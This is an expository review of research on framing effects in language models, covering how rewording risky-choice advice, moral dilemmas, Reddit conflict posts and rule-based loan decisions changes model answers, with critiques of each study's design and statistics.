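### Asking for advice

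People who ask a chatbot for advice about a risky decision usually describe it in their own words. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording changes the advice, using 240 scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Seven models had to give a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain.

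The recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases, but it reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". These two account for 92% of the changes, so when the advice changed, the loss wording nearly always made it one step more cautious. The share of recommendations that changed ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

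Chance explains only a small part of this. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and ran each prompt three times on three of the models. Two runs of the same prompt gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time, even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. A gain prompt and a loss prompt gave different recommendations 34.3% of the time. When every prompt stated both probabilities, the two wordings gave different recommendations only about as often as repeated runs of the same prompt.

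It is harder to say whether the more cautious advice was a mistake. The frame here is a single figure, where information leakage is most plausible. A user who writes that their plan has a 40% chance of not working may be having doubts, and a good adviser might take those doubts into account. An earlier test of GPT-3.5 has the same problem, more severely. The prompts in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) describe a doctor commenting on a medicine tested on 100 patients, and include either the fact that 70 improved or the fact that 30 did not. The model must then predict how that doctor would rate the medicine. If the model treats the wording as the doctor's own, it is reasonable for it to predict a higher rating when the prompt mentions the 70 who improved.

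Neither experiment can separate this kind of inference from a simple reaction to negative words. A further experiment could do so by adding a sentence explaining that a coin toss had decided how to phrase the probability. If the model was drawing conclusions about the speaker, the effect should then disappear.

### Are reasoning models immune?

Ge and colleagues report that gain-loss framing hardly affected reasoning models but strongly affected conversational ones. They also gave the same questions to 360 people and were surprised to find them less sensitive to framing than the conversational models. Chandramouli and Gernand cite the result for reasoning models when explaining why they tested none.

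However, the appendix shows that the gain and loss versions describe different outcomes. In one pair, the gain version offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain gain of 3,500, while the loss version offers an 80% chance of *losing* 5,000 or a certain *loss* of 3,500. The other two pairs in the study have the same mirrored structure. In the disease problem, by contrast, the sure program leaves the same 200 people alive under both wordings. Kahneman and Tversky had a separate name for a reversal of preferences between mirrored gambles, the reflection effect.

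The way the study measures consistency fits this design. Let p be the share of runs in which a model picks the gamble when the outcomes are gains, and q the share when they are losses. The consistency score is

1 − |p − (1 − q)|,

averaged over the questions. A model gets a perfect score when q = 1 − p, which means that its preference reverses. For a real change of frame, the perfect score should go to a model for which p and q are equal. The table shows the scores of four imaginary decision-makers on the pair above.

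| Decision-maker | Takes the gamble for gains (p) | Takes the gamble for losses (q) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better expected payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Prefers a sure gain but gambles to avoid a loss | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always picks the sure amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so a model that goes by expected payoff should accept it when the 4,000 is a gain and reject it when it is a loss. The reasoning models did roughly this, which explains why they scored well. But the second row, the pattern that made framing effects in people famous, scores just as well, and so does choosing at random. Random choice may be why people looked so consistent, since the mathematical model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the human answers implied that people chose almost at random between stated losses.

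The study therefore provides little direct evidence about gain-loss framing, but it does show that reasoning models are good at finding the option with the higher expected payoff. The choices of the three leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 or above with those of an ideal payoff-maximiser, compared with below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. Mathematical training seems to be responsible for the difference, since a version of the small model Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models, unlike the ordinary version.

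In the study's one clean test of a change in description, the researchers swapped the order of the two options. This had almost no effect on the reasoning models but a strong effect on the conversational ones. The researchers also replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, which changed the conversational models' choices greatly and those of the leading reasoning models less. This comparison, too, changes more than the description, because 20 past results leave some doubt about the true probabilities.

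A model that chooses by expected payoff should be unaffected by a change of frame as long as one option has the higher payoff. In the disease problem, the two programs have the same expected payoff, so the calculation doesn't settle the choice and the wording could still affect it. The calculation doesn't settle much real advice either. The startup prompt, for instance, gives no information about how much the investment might return or how badly the user would miss the money.

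This could explain why reasoning models still seemed susceptible to framing in the advice study. GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 33.4% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6%, close to the average for all seven models. Ge and colleagues had found Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other reasoning models, to be insensitive to framing. On the 32 conversational scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in only 14.1% of cases, compared with 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini, so reasoning may still help. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly by giving reasoning models the same frames with and without a calculable best answer.

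### Rewordings that change the facts

Of these studies, the one that tested the most models has a different problem. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which every living person must choose option A or B, and some who choose B may die. They wrote two versions of the prompt, which they describe as logically equivalent. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first version and 68.8% with the second.

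The two prompts do not state the same facts. The following table shows what each one tells the reader about their own fate.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A and most people choose A | You survive | Not stated |
| You choose A and most people choose B | You survive | You survive |
| You choose B and most people choose A | You die | You die |
| You choose B and most people choose B | Not stated | You survive |

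Each prompt leaves out an important outcome. Wang and Zhang include both outcomes in their own table, and most readers would probably infer the same ones. But the first version states that everyone who picks A will survive and never states that anyone who picks B will. The second never states that people who pick A will survive if A wins, and it presents a majority for B as the way to save everyone. In both cases, the models mostly chose the option that the prompt made look better. Even with the gaps filled, the second version would emphasize the good of the group more, so the difference between the prompts would be emphasis framing. A fairer test would list all four outcomes in both prompts.

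The result still shows that a prompt can matter a great deal, though the size of the effect varied widely between developers. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%. In an exploratory analysis, the gap was much smaller in runs with visible reasoning (0.3% against 25.4%) than in runs without it (5.4% against 81.1%). Perhaps a model that reasons at length works out the missing outcomes and notices that A is safe either way. But the two sets of runs may also include different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

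Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, deliberately changed the facts. They took 1,000 clearly positive or negative sentences from Amazon reviews and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite feeling. They illustrate this by turning "I won the highest prize" into "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". Five people and eleven models then judged whether each new sentence was positive or negative overall.

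The models' judgments correlated with people's, at 0.52 for GPT-3.5 (the lowest), 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. People were more easily swayed by something positive added to bad news than by something negative added to good news, and so was every model except GPT-4o. In one of the cases where people and models differed, everyone who read "I love it! But it's too expensive" considered it positive, while GPT-5-mini gave more weight to the complaint.

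Losing all one's friends is a new fact, so a model that changes its judgment when this clause is added does not violate framing invariance. A model that ignored the clause would be over-invariant. The study shows that models weigh mixed news roughly as people do. In a side check that tests wording more directly, Lior and colleagues paraphrased the sentences without changing the facts, and the models kept the same positive or negative label only a little over 70% of the time.

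In the last experiment, the text stays the same and only the question about it changes. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, collected cases from law, medicine and finance and asked about each one in many ways. In one legal case, someone wants to file a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed. The correct category is "courts", and the questions include "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" Other questions suggest a wrong answer, for example by mentioning the user's dissatisfaction with the shop and then asking whether this is a consumer question.

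Nine open models, none of them reasoning models, answered between 52% and 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. No model answered every question about any single case correctly, but that is a strict standard because each case had about 63 questions. A model that got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would have a perfect record on only 4% of cases.

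The multiple-choice results are more useful because they include a neutral question for comparison. Accuracy was 55% to 62% with the neutral question and 70% to 90% when the question named the right answer. When it named a wrong answer, accuracy was 48% to 62%, and seven of the nine models did worse than with the neutral question. The facts of the case were the same throughout, so the questions influenced the answers. Some of the errors are debatable, because a dispute with a shop could reasonably be both a courts question and a consumer question, but Kim and colleagues allow only one correct category.

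### Why the reported effects differ so much

Part of the disagreement comes from the answers that models were allowed to give. GPT-4o-mini was tested in both the card study and the advice study. When it had to choose between two options without cards, its gap was 60 points. When it could also answer "uncertain", its recommendation changed in 63.3% of cases, but it switched between yes and no in only 2.0%. The two studies used different scenarios, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the frame would seem to have a large effect on this model if it were forced to choose, but hardly any if only complete reversals were counted.

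The exact sentences matter as well. Chandramouli and Gernand compared each original scenario with two paraphrases. Without cards, the gap varied between the three versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, it varied by 35 to 48 points even with cards. Each version had 60 runs per frame, so chance could produce a difference of 7 points but is very unlikely to produce one of 50. We therefore can't tell from a study that uses a single pair of prompts, such as the voting study, how much of the effect comes from the frame and how much from those particular sentences.

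Memorised problems may also distort the results, most likely in the outbreak scenario. Once they had cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were almost unaffected by the wording of the other three topics. But when the outbreak prompt said that 400 people would die, they chose the safe option in only 73% and 66% of runs, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the models may be responding to a familiar textbook problem or to the explicit mention of death.

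The two outbreak prompts also differ in what they state. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, the disease was expected to "kill" 600 people, but here the outbreak is expected only to "affect" 600. The gain version says that 200 people are saved but not what happens to the other 400, who might fall ill and recover. Only the loss version says that they die. Changing "affect" to "kill" in both versions would remove this difference, and testing a new topic with the same stakes would show whether the familiarity of the story also affects the models' choices.

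## Do moral verdicts change when a dilemma is retold?

In most of the experiments on gains and losses, a model had to choose an option or give advice. Other researchers have tested whether moral verdicts, such as who is to blame for a quarrel, change when the story is told differently or the question is reworded. Psychologists ran such experiments on people first, and their results provide a baseline.

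### How much does wording change people's verdicts?

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and someone could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave dilemmas of this kind to two groups of people, one with "kill" wording and the other with "save" wording. The wording strongly influenced the answers, even though the outcomes were identical. People were more likely to agree with diverting the trolley when the text described this as saving the five rather than killing the one. This is emphasis framing, because each wording names a different consequence of the same act. The order of the dilemmas also affected the answers in one series, but had no major effect in two others.

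*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the options in terms of good outcomes in one version and bad outcomes in the other. In experiments that gave each version to a different group, the groups' answers differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results more readily than weak ones reduced this estimate to 0.22.

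For a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a d of 0.50 is roughly the difference between 61% and 39% saying yes, and a d of 0.22 roughly that between 55% and 45%. Tversky and Kahneman's original result converts to a d of about 1.2, which is unusually large. About 85% of the effects in the analysis came from the disease problem or a modified version of it, so we can't infer much about other moral dilemmas from the average.

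*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) collects framing experiments, most of which changed the order of the stories. On average, the share of people making a given judgment differed between versions by about 20 percentage points. Demaree-Cotton concluded that a randomly chosen person had about a 20% chance of judging differently if given the other version.

McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups doesn't measure the chance that framing changes a person's verdict. In one experiment, 88% of people judged it worse to deceive a friend than a stranger when the story about the stranger came first, and 66% did when the story about the friend came first. The order must matter to at least 22% of people, but it could matter to as many as 46%, if 34% would make that judgment only when the stranger came first and 12% only when the friend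 did. For this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* for showing both versions to the same people. A 20-point gap between groups of people also isn't comparable to a 20% flip rate in a model.

### Everyday conflicts retold

The largest test on language models used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models choose among five verdicts: the narrator is to blame, the other party is, both are, neither is, or more information is needed. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways.

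Three rewrites were surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Six inserted a sentence meant to sway the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The remaining two were meant to change the point of view. One was a first-person account without Reddit's slang, and the other was a third-person account about "the main person". The table shows how many verdicts changed.

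| Model | Same post run again | Surface edits | Persuasive sentences | Point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

The first column shows how often verdicts changed across three identical runs. Surface edits changed verdicts at most slightly more often than that, while the point-of-view rewrites changed about a quarter of them. Across all 11 rewrites, 58% of the changes affected whether the narrator was judged to be at fault at all.

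Rewriting a post changed the verdict more often in unclear cases. Only 8.9% of verdicts that blamed just the other party changed, compared with either 30.2% or 54.0% of verdicts that blamed nobody (the paper gives both figures). Verdicts were also more likely to change after a rewrite if they had been inconsistent when the researchers reran the same post.

It is less certain that the point of view caused the flips in the last column. The original posts were already in the first person, yet the first-person rewrite still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite. The question did change, though. For the original posts, the prompt asked whether the narrator was "the asshole" and offered the forum's own labels. For the first-person rewrites, it offered labels such as "At_Fault" and didn't mention Reddit. A driver who dents a parked car by accident is at fault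 without being an asshole, so the two prompts can call for different verdicts on the same story.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" strongly affected models' moral verdicts. Much of the 24.3% may therefore come from the labels and the loss of the Reddit setting. A fair test of point of view would use the same question and labels for every version.

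### Is the narrator's point of view evidence?

Some of the flips may also be justified. People who describe their own quarrels have a reason to leave out their worst behaviour. A careful reader might allow for this, and would have less reason to do so if a neutral observer gave the same account. The point of view would then leak information about what happened. Demaree-Cotton makes a related argument about dilemmas that ask what "you" should do in one version and what "Jim" should do in another. Readers know a lot about their own motives, feelings and abilities but can only guess at Jim's, so the two versions may differ in morally relevant ways.

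The human results don't fit this argument neatly. Demaree-Cotton cites a 2013 study by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich about whether someone is morally obliged to shoot one person to save others. Among non-philosophers, 19% said "you" were obliged to shoot and 53% said "Jim" was. Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. If the word "you" gave everyone the same relevant information, it should have moved both groups in the same direction. Philosophers may infer different things about themselves than other people do, but anyone making the argument would then need to specify what those things are.

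If models distrust the narrator, a neutral retelling should make the narrator look better. But across the two point-of-view rewrites combined, more verdicts changed from clearing the narrator to blaming them (1,852) than the reverse (1,254). This fits better with models being gentler towards people who ask about their own behaviour. The evidence is weak, however, because the labels changed too and only one of the two rewrites was in the third person. Adding a sentence to every version saying that the other party accepts the account as complete would remove the reason for distrust, and any remaining effect of point of view would then be harder to defend.

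The rewrites may also have altered the facts. In one third-person example, "my ex" became "their partner" and the text no longer revealed that the ex was a man. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts of all kinds. Both found the central conflict intact in every post, but one marked unintended changes in 19% of the posts and the other in 8%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a new point of view can subtly change how intentional an act seems, which may matter morally.

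The persuasive sentences more clearly added evidence, and models did not simply side with the narrator. In one post, a man tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody when the post ended by asking whether he was the asshole, but three of the four blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". The new ending changed his attitude to the events but not the events themselves. A reader might reasonably think worse of someone who upsets a partner and sees no fault in it, although putting all the blame on him seems a strong reaction to one sentence.

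### Changing how the model is asked

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the request while keeping the story the same. On 100 posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when models were asked to explain their verdict before giving it instead of afterwards. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets the rules for a conversation, changed an average of 22.5% of verdicts, ranging from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1, even though GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when given the same prompt again.

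When the models received only the post, with no instructions or labels, 55% of verdicts differed from the originals. The models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of these answers, down from 38.2%, and gave no verdict in 21%. Someone who tells a chatbot their story may therefore get a gentler response than they would in a structured test.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the form of the request matters more than changes to the story, but their comparison doesn't quite support this. They chose the 100 posts to include equal numbers from each of GPT-4.1's verdict categories, so the sample overrepresented unclear cases, whose verdicts flip easily. In the full collection, more than half of the original verdicts blamed only the other party, and those were the most stable. Another problem is that the system-prompt version used shorter definitions of the labels.

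The 55% figure is especially uncertain because another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the free-form answers into the five categories. In a check, it agreed with two human raters only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 67.8% of the time. Some of the apparent flips must be sorting errors. Agreement was much higher on whether an answer blamed the narrator at all, so the shift towards gentler answers is better supported than the exact flip rate.

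Reasoning at length made little difference to consistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured requests in 69.2% of cases with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did so in 61.3% of cases, and V3 did so in 58.6%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent.

The reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer, may explain why the gains were small. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label 9,819 traces and found that in 58.3% of them, the reasoning model took a side in the first third of its analysis, before properly considering both people. Only 28.4% of the traces included a test that could have changed the conclusion. Such tests appeared in 50% of Claude's traces and 14% of those from QwQ-32B, whose verdicts were also the least stable of the reasoning models.

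However, a model's verdicts all agreed in only 37.9% of cases when it checked its reasoning under every form of request, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Different models tended to check themselves on the same posts, so ambiguous stories probably lead to both more checking and more disagreement, and the gap doesn't mean that checking makes verdicts worse.

### "Should" and "should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas, changing only the proposal that the model had to judge. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, but he could easily rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree that he should rob the store or, in a separate prompt, that he should not.

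To compare the answers, Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action. By this measure, endorsement among four small open models rose from 24% with "should" to 77% with "should not". The agreement columns below show the models' original answers.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Counted as endorsement ("should") | Counted as endorsement ("should not") |
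|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 37% | 21% |

The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals, with or without the word "not". Because the scoring counted disagreement with a negated proposal as endorsement of the action, their measured endorsement rose 53 points when "not" was added. The models may have ignored the word, as Elkins and Chun suspect, or they may have been inclined to disagree with any proposal.

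Disagreeing with both proposals can be consistent, because "he should do it" and "he should not do it" are *contraries*, which can't both be true but can both be false. Exactly one of two *contradictories* must be true. The contradictory of "he should do it" is "it is not the case that he should do it", which leaves open whether he may. In another dilemma, a poor parent with pacifist values is offered a well-paid job making weapons. Someone who thinks the parent may take the job but doesn't have to should reject both "should" and "should not".

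For this reason, a consistent model's rates of agreement with the two proposals can total less than 100% but not more. The small models' rates total 47%, which could in principle reflect a view that most of the actions were optional. The Chinese models' rates total 116%, so they must have tended to agree with both proposals on some dilemmas, which is inconsistent.

Elkins and Chun think the innocent explanation rarely applies. Two people read 198 of the responses, including the short justifications, and classified only one as saying the action was permissible but not required. This is fairly good evidence, although the prompt may have discouraged such answers by offering only "agree" and "disagree".

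The human coding also found that 39 of 102 responses scored as endorsing the action did not endorse it. In 25 of these, the justification opposed the action, and most of the rest were uncertain or refused to judge. One reason for the mismatch is that a response can reject a prohibition on the action without recommending it. Another is that the one-word answer contradicted the justification in 13% of all coded responses and 32% of those from small models.

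After correcting for this, Elkins and Chun estimate that 34% of responses from all 16 models truly supported the action when the proposal said "should" and 26% when it said "should not". Support therefore falls instead of rising sharply. The experiment is good evidence that small models give unreliable agree-or-disagree answers, but not that they start to favour robbery when a proposal says not to rob.

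The larger models were not always consistent either. In the robbery dilemma, the US commercial models rejected "should not rob" 98% of the time. But they always agreed with a longer proposal, that the father should not save his daughter if it meant robbing the store. If robbing the store to save her isn't wrong, it's hard to see why he shouldn't do it. Unlike the simple pair, these two proposals differ in more than the word "not", so the conflict may come partly from the longer proposal's awkward wording.

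Reasoning looked more helpful here than it did with the Reddit posts. Elkins and Chun found that Grok 4.1's apparent endorsement differed by up to 20 points across four phrasings with reasoning, and by up to 47 without it. This is only one pair of models. Careful reading may help more with working out what "not" applies to than with deciding who is to blame for a quarrel.

### Saying "no" and doing nothing

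The answer to a yes-or-no question can reflect both *omission bias*, a preference for inaction over action, and a preference for the word "no". Both favour "no" when the question is "Should you divert the trolley?", but they conflict when it is "Should you leave the trolley on its course?", because "no" then means taking action.

Asking both questions separates a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no". Suppose a model chooses inaction 85% of the time with the first question and 55% with the second. If the two tendencies add up, the preference for inaction is 20 points, the amount by which the 70% average exceeds an even split. The tendency to answer "no" accounts for 15 points, half the difference between the two rates.

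In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) first compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study with 490 participants confirmed this. The researchers also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the physical action stayed the same. The human participants showed no such tendency, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site.

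Only the preference for "no" violates framing invariance. Whether someone acts or stands by is part of the situation, so a model with a stronger omission bias than most people may be morally mistaken without contradicting itself. A model that recommends diverting the trolley under one phrasing of the question and leaving it alone under another does contradict itself.

A bias toward answering "no" could also explain Elkins and Chun's results for small models. A model that disagreed with three quarters of all proposals, regardless of content, would appear to endorse the action 25% of the time when the wording was "should" and 75% of the time when it was "should not". Elkins and Chun found almost exactly these rates. This explanation is only a possibility, because the two teams tested different models.

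Cheung and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from fine-tuning, the further training companies use to make a model behave well as a chatbot. They warn, according to 404 Media, that the moral intuitions of developers and ordinary users can be a poor guide for this training. Asking models both forms of the question before and after fine-tuning would show whether fine-tuning makes them more likely to say "no", more reluctant to act, or both.

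## Do models notice when the situation itself has changed?

Retelling a dilemma changes some of a model's moral verdicts. But even if its verdicts never changed, that wouldn't prove they depended on the facts, because a program that denied every loan application would be just as stable.

A full test therefore has two parts. The researcher changes the wording while keeping the facts fixed, and separately changes a fact that should affect the answer while keeping the wording as close to the original as possible. Together, the two parts have four possible outcomes.

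| | Answer changes with the relevant fact | Answer ignores the relevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer stays the same when only the wording changes** | The model responds to the facts and not the frame | The model is over-invariant, like the program that always denies |
| **Answer changes when only the wording changes** | The model responds to both, or answers partly at random | The model responds to the frame and misses the facts |

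A model that answers at random can seem sensitive to the facts, because its answer will often change after a fact changes. Researchers should therefore check that the new answer is correct, or at least that answers change more often than random variation alone would cause.

Kunievsky and Evans (2025) formally define the two sides in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. Their *consistency* condition is framing invariance, with a prompt's purpose in place of the situation. Their *sensitivity* condition requires prompts with different purposes to produce different distributions of answers. This is too strict for yes-or-no decisions. If a lender requires a credit score of 680, it should deny applicants with scores of 672 and 660 alike. Someone must decide in advance which changes should affect the answer, and this is easiest when there is an explicit rule.

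### A hardship story and a credit score

Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, used such rules to test both changes in the description and changes in the situation. In one case, a model must decide whether to approve a mortgage refinancing. The rules require a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to deny. One version of the prompt adds a vivid story about insecure housing and personal danger. Another version adds a neutral passage of similar length, on a subject such as a botanical garden, to check whether length alone affects the decision. A third version raises the score to 700, which makes approval correct.

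The hardship story adds facts instead of redescribing the existing ones. It tests whether a model can ignore facts that the rules exclude, an ability closely related to framing invariance.

Chun and Elkins wrote nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage, and tested eight models on them. The share of favourable decisions was only 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional stories than with the neutral passages (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). Only 2.9% of 6,734 matched pairs of answers differed, counting changes in either direction.

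When the evidence changed, the models gave the correct new decision 82.2% of the time. Nearly all the failures came from two grade appeals that depended on documentation, where the models were right only about half the time. In four loan and triage cases, they were right 97% to 100% of the time. Chun and Elkins think the rules about documents were harder to interpret, which is plausible. But the models often failed to respond to new evidence in those two appeals, so their stability there is poor evidence that they were following the facts. The loan and triage results are much more convincing.

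The models may have ignored the story only because the original prompt labelled it inadmissible and told them to ignore it. Without that label and instruction, the stories raised favourable decisions by 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. In the hardest version, Chun and Elkins also deleted the rules against considering hardship and placed the story among the facts of the case. The shift was then 2.4 points, inside the 3-point margin they treat as negligible. However, the confidence interval runs from −1.1 to +5.8, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of nearly 6 points.

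Three models made every decision correctly when the thresholds were unusual, such as a credit score of 723, so familiar cut-offs don't explain the result either. A one-line instruction to approve regardless of the rules did reverse the decisions of seven of the eight models, so the prompt could still influence them.

The main limitation is that these cases require little judgement, because comparing 672 with 680 settles the decision. Chun and Elkins also tried three cases without a clear answer, where an emotional story would be most likely to matter. In one, which asked whether a student had made "substantial progress", emotional stories raised favourable decisions by 8.2 points, but the interval ran from −1.5 to +17.9, which is too wide to show whether the stories had an effect.

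Chun and Elkins also say the effect is about 100 times smaller than in people. Their human figures come from other experiments, including studies of jurors whom a judge had told to disregard evidence. Nobody has tested people on these nine cases, and they might also find it easy to see that 672 is less than 680.

### Changing a single letter

Without an explicit rule, a model has to work out which facts matter. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* by editing 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research so that each one's meaning changed but most of its words stayed the same. In the smallest edit, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him".

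Each of 374 Americans rated either the original or the edited scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets. The table gives the average ratings for some of the edits.

| Edit | People: before | People: after | GPT-4o-mini: before | GPT-4o-mini: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 | 0.48 | −3.90 | −3.82 |
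| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner → its key | 3.36 | −0.47 | 3.64 | 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed after the first three edits. Its rating did change for the rats, though it still rated killing them as unethical. Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings changed far more than those of any model.

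| | Average change in rating | Correlation with people: original scenarios | Correlation with people: edited scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| CENTAUR | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

All four models matched people almost perfectly on the original scenarios, but the edits showed that much of this agreement depended on those particular scenarios. Testing only the originals could therefore have made the models' judgments seem more like people's than they were. Even CENTAUR, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, did no better than ordinary Llama.

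Some of the edits are odd enough to make the comparison less clear. In one, a person closes a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", which a reader might take for a mistake. The instructions told both people and models that strange words were not errors, but people's ratings of the edited scenarios still varied widely. The prisoner scenario doesn't have this problem, because "rightfully convicted" is ordinary English. GPT-4o-mini gave a campaign to free such prisoners nearly the highest possible rating.

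The models are also old. GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from early 2023, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 date from July 2024, and none of the four is a reasoning model. The study clearly demonstrates over-invariance, but it can't show how common the problem is in the models of late 2026. The claim in its title is also much broader than results from four models can support.

The contrast with the loan cases is more likely due to the prompts than to the models' age alone. The loan prompt stated which number mattered, while nothing in the prisoner scenario pointed to the word "rightfully". Age doesn't fully explain the contrast because Chun and Elkins's eight models included Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which are older and smaller than Llama 3.1 70B. The eight together were right at least 97% of the time when a credit score or a vital sign changed, so the small models must usually have been right too.

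### More vivid, or a different fact?

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed moral dilemmas in ways they expected to affect judgments. Their collection, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Each dilemma has up to three variants, all of which strengthen the case for breaking the rule.

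| Variant | Change to the hostage story | What kind of change is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | Partly spells out what the story implied, partly adds a benefit |
| Emotion | The hostages' screams and pleas break through on a recording | Mostly adds vividness |
| Relationship | The hostages are "your family" | Changes a fact |

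Sauter and Schirmer asked 22 models about each version 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the options. They measured how much more often a model chose to break the rule with a variant than with the original story. If a model chooses to kill the leader in 30% of runs with the original and 40% with a variant, the shift is 10 points. Most of the average shifts were between 5 and 15 points, and nearly all the models chose to break the rule more often.

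A changed answer means something different in each variant. Anyone would expect hostages to be terrified, so a model that changes its answer after reading about their screams is responding largely to emphasis. The family variant changes who is in danger. Many people think we owe more to our families than to strangers, but a strict utilitarian would say the relationship shouldn't matter, so neither changing the answer nor keeping it is clearly a mistake. The consequences variant is mixed, because preventing further crimes is a reason to act that the original story didn't mention.

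On the 108 dilemmas that had all three variants, open models shifted by an average of 11.1 points for consequences, 5.8 for emotion and 4.8 for relationship. Closed models shifted by 9.1, 7.7 and 6.3. Making the suffering more vivid moved the models at least as much as putting a relative or friend in danger. We would not expect this from models that responded only to the facts, unless they gave personal ties little weight.

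In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the order was reversed, with shifts of 12.2 points for relationship, 10.5 for emotion and 8.3 for consequences. These differences are small for a survey of this size, and participants were told to follow their first intuition, which may have reduced the influence of consequences.

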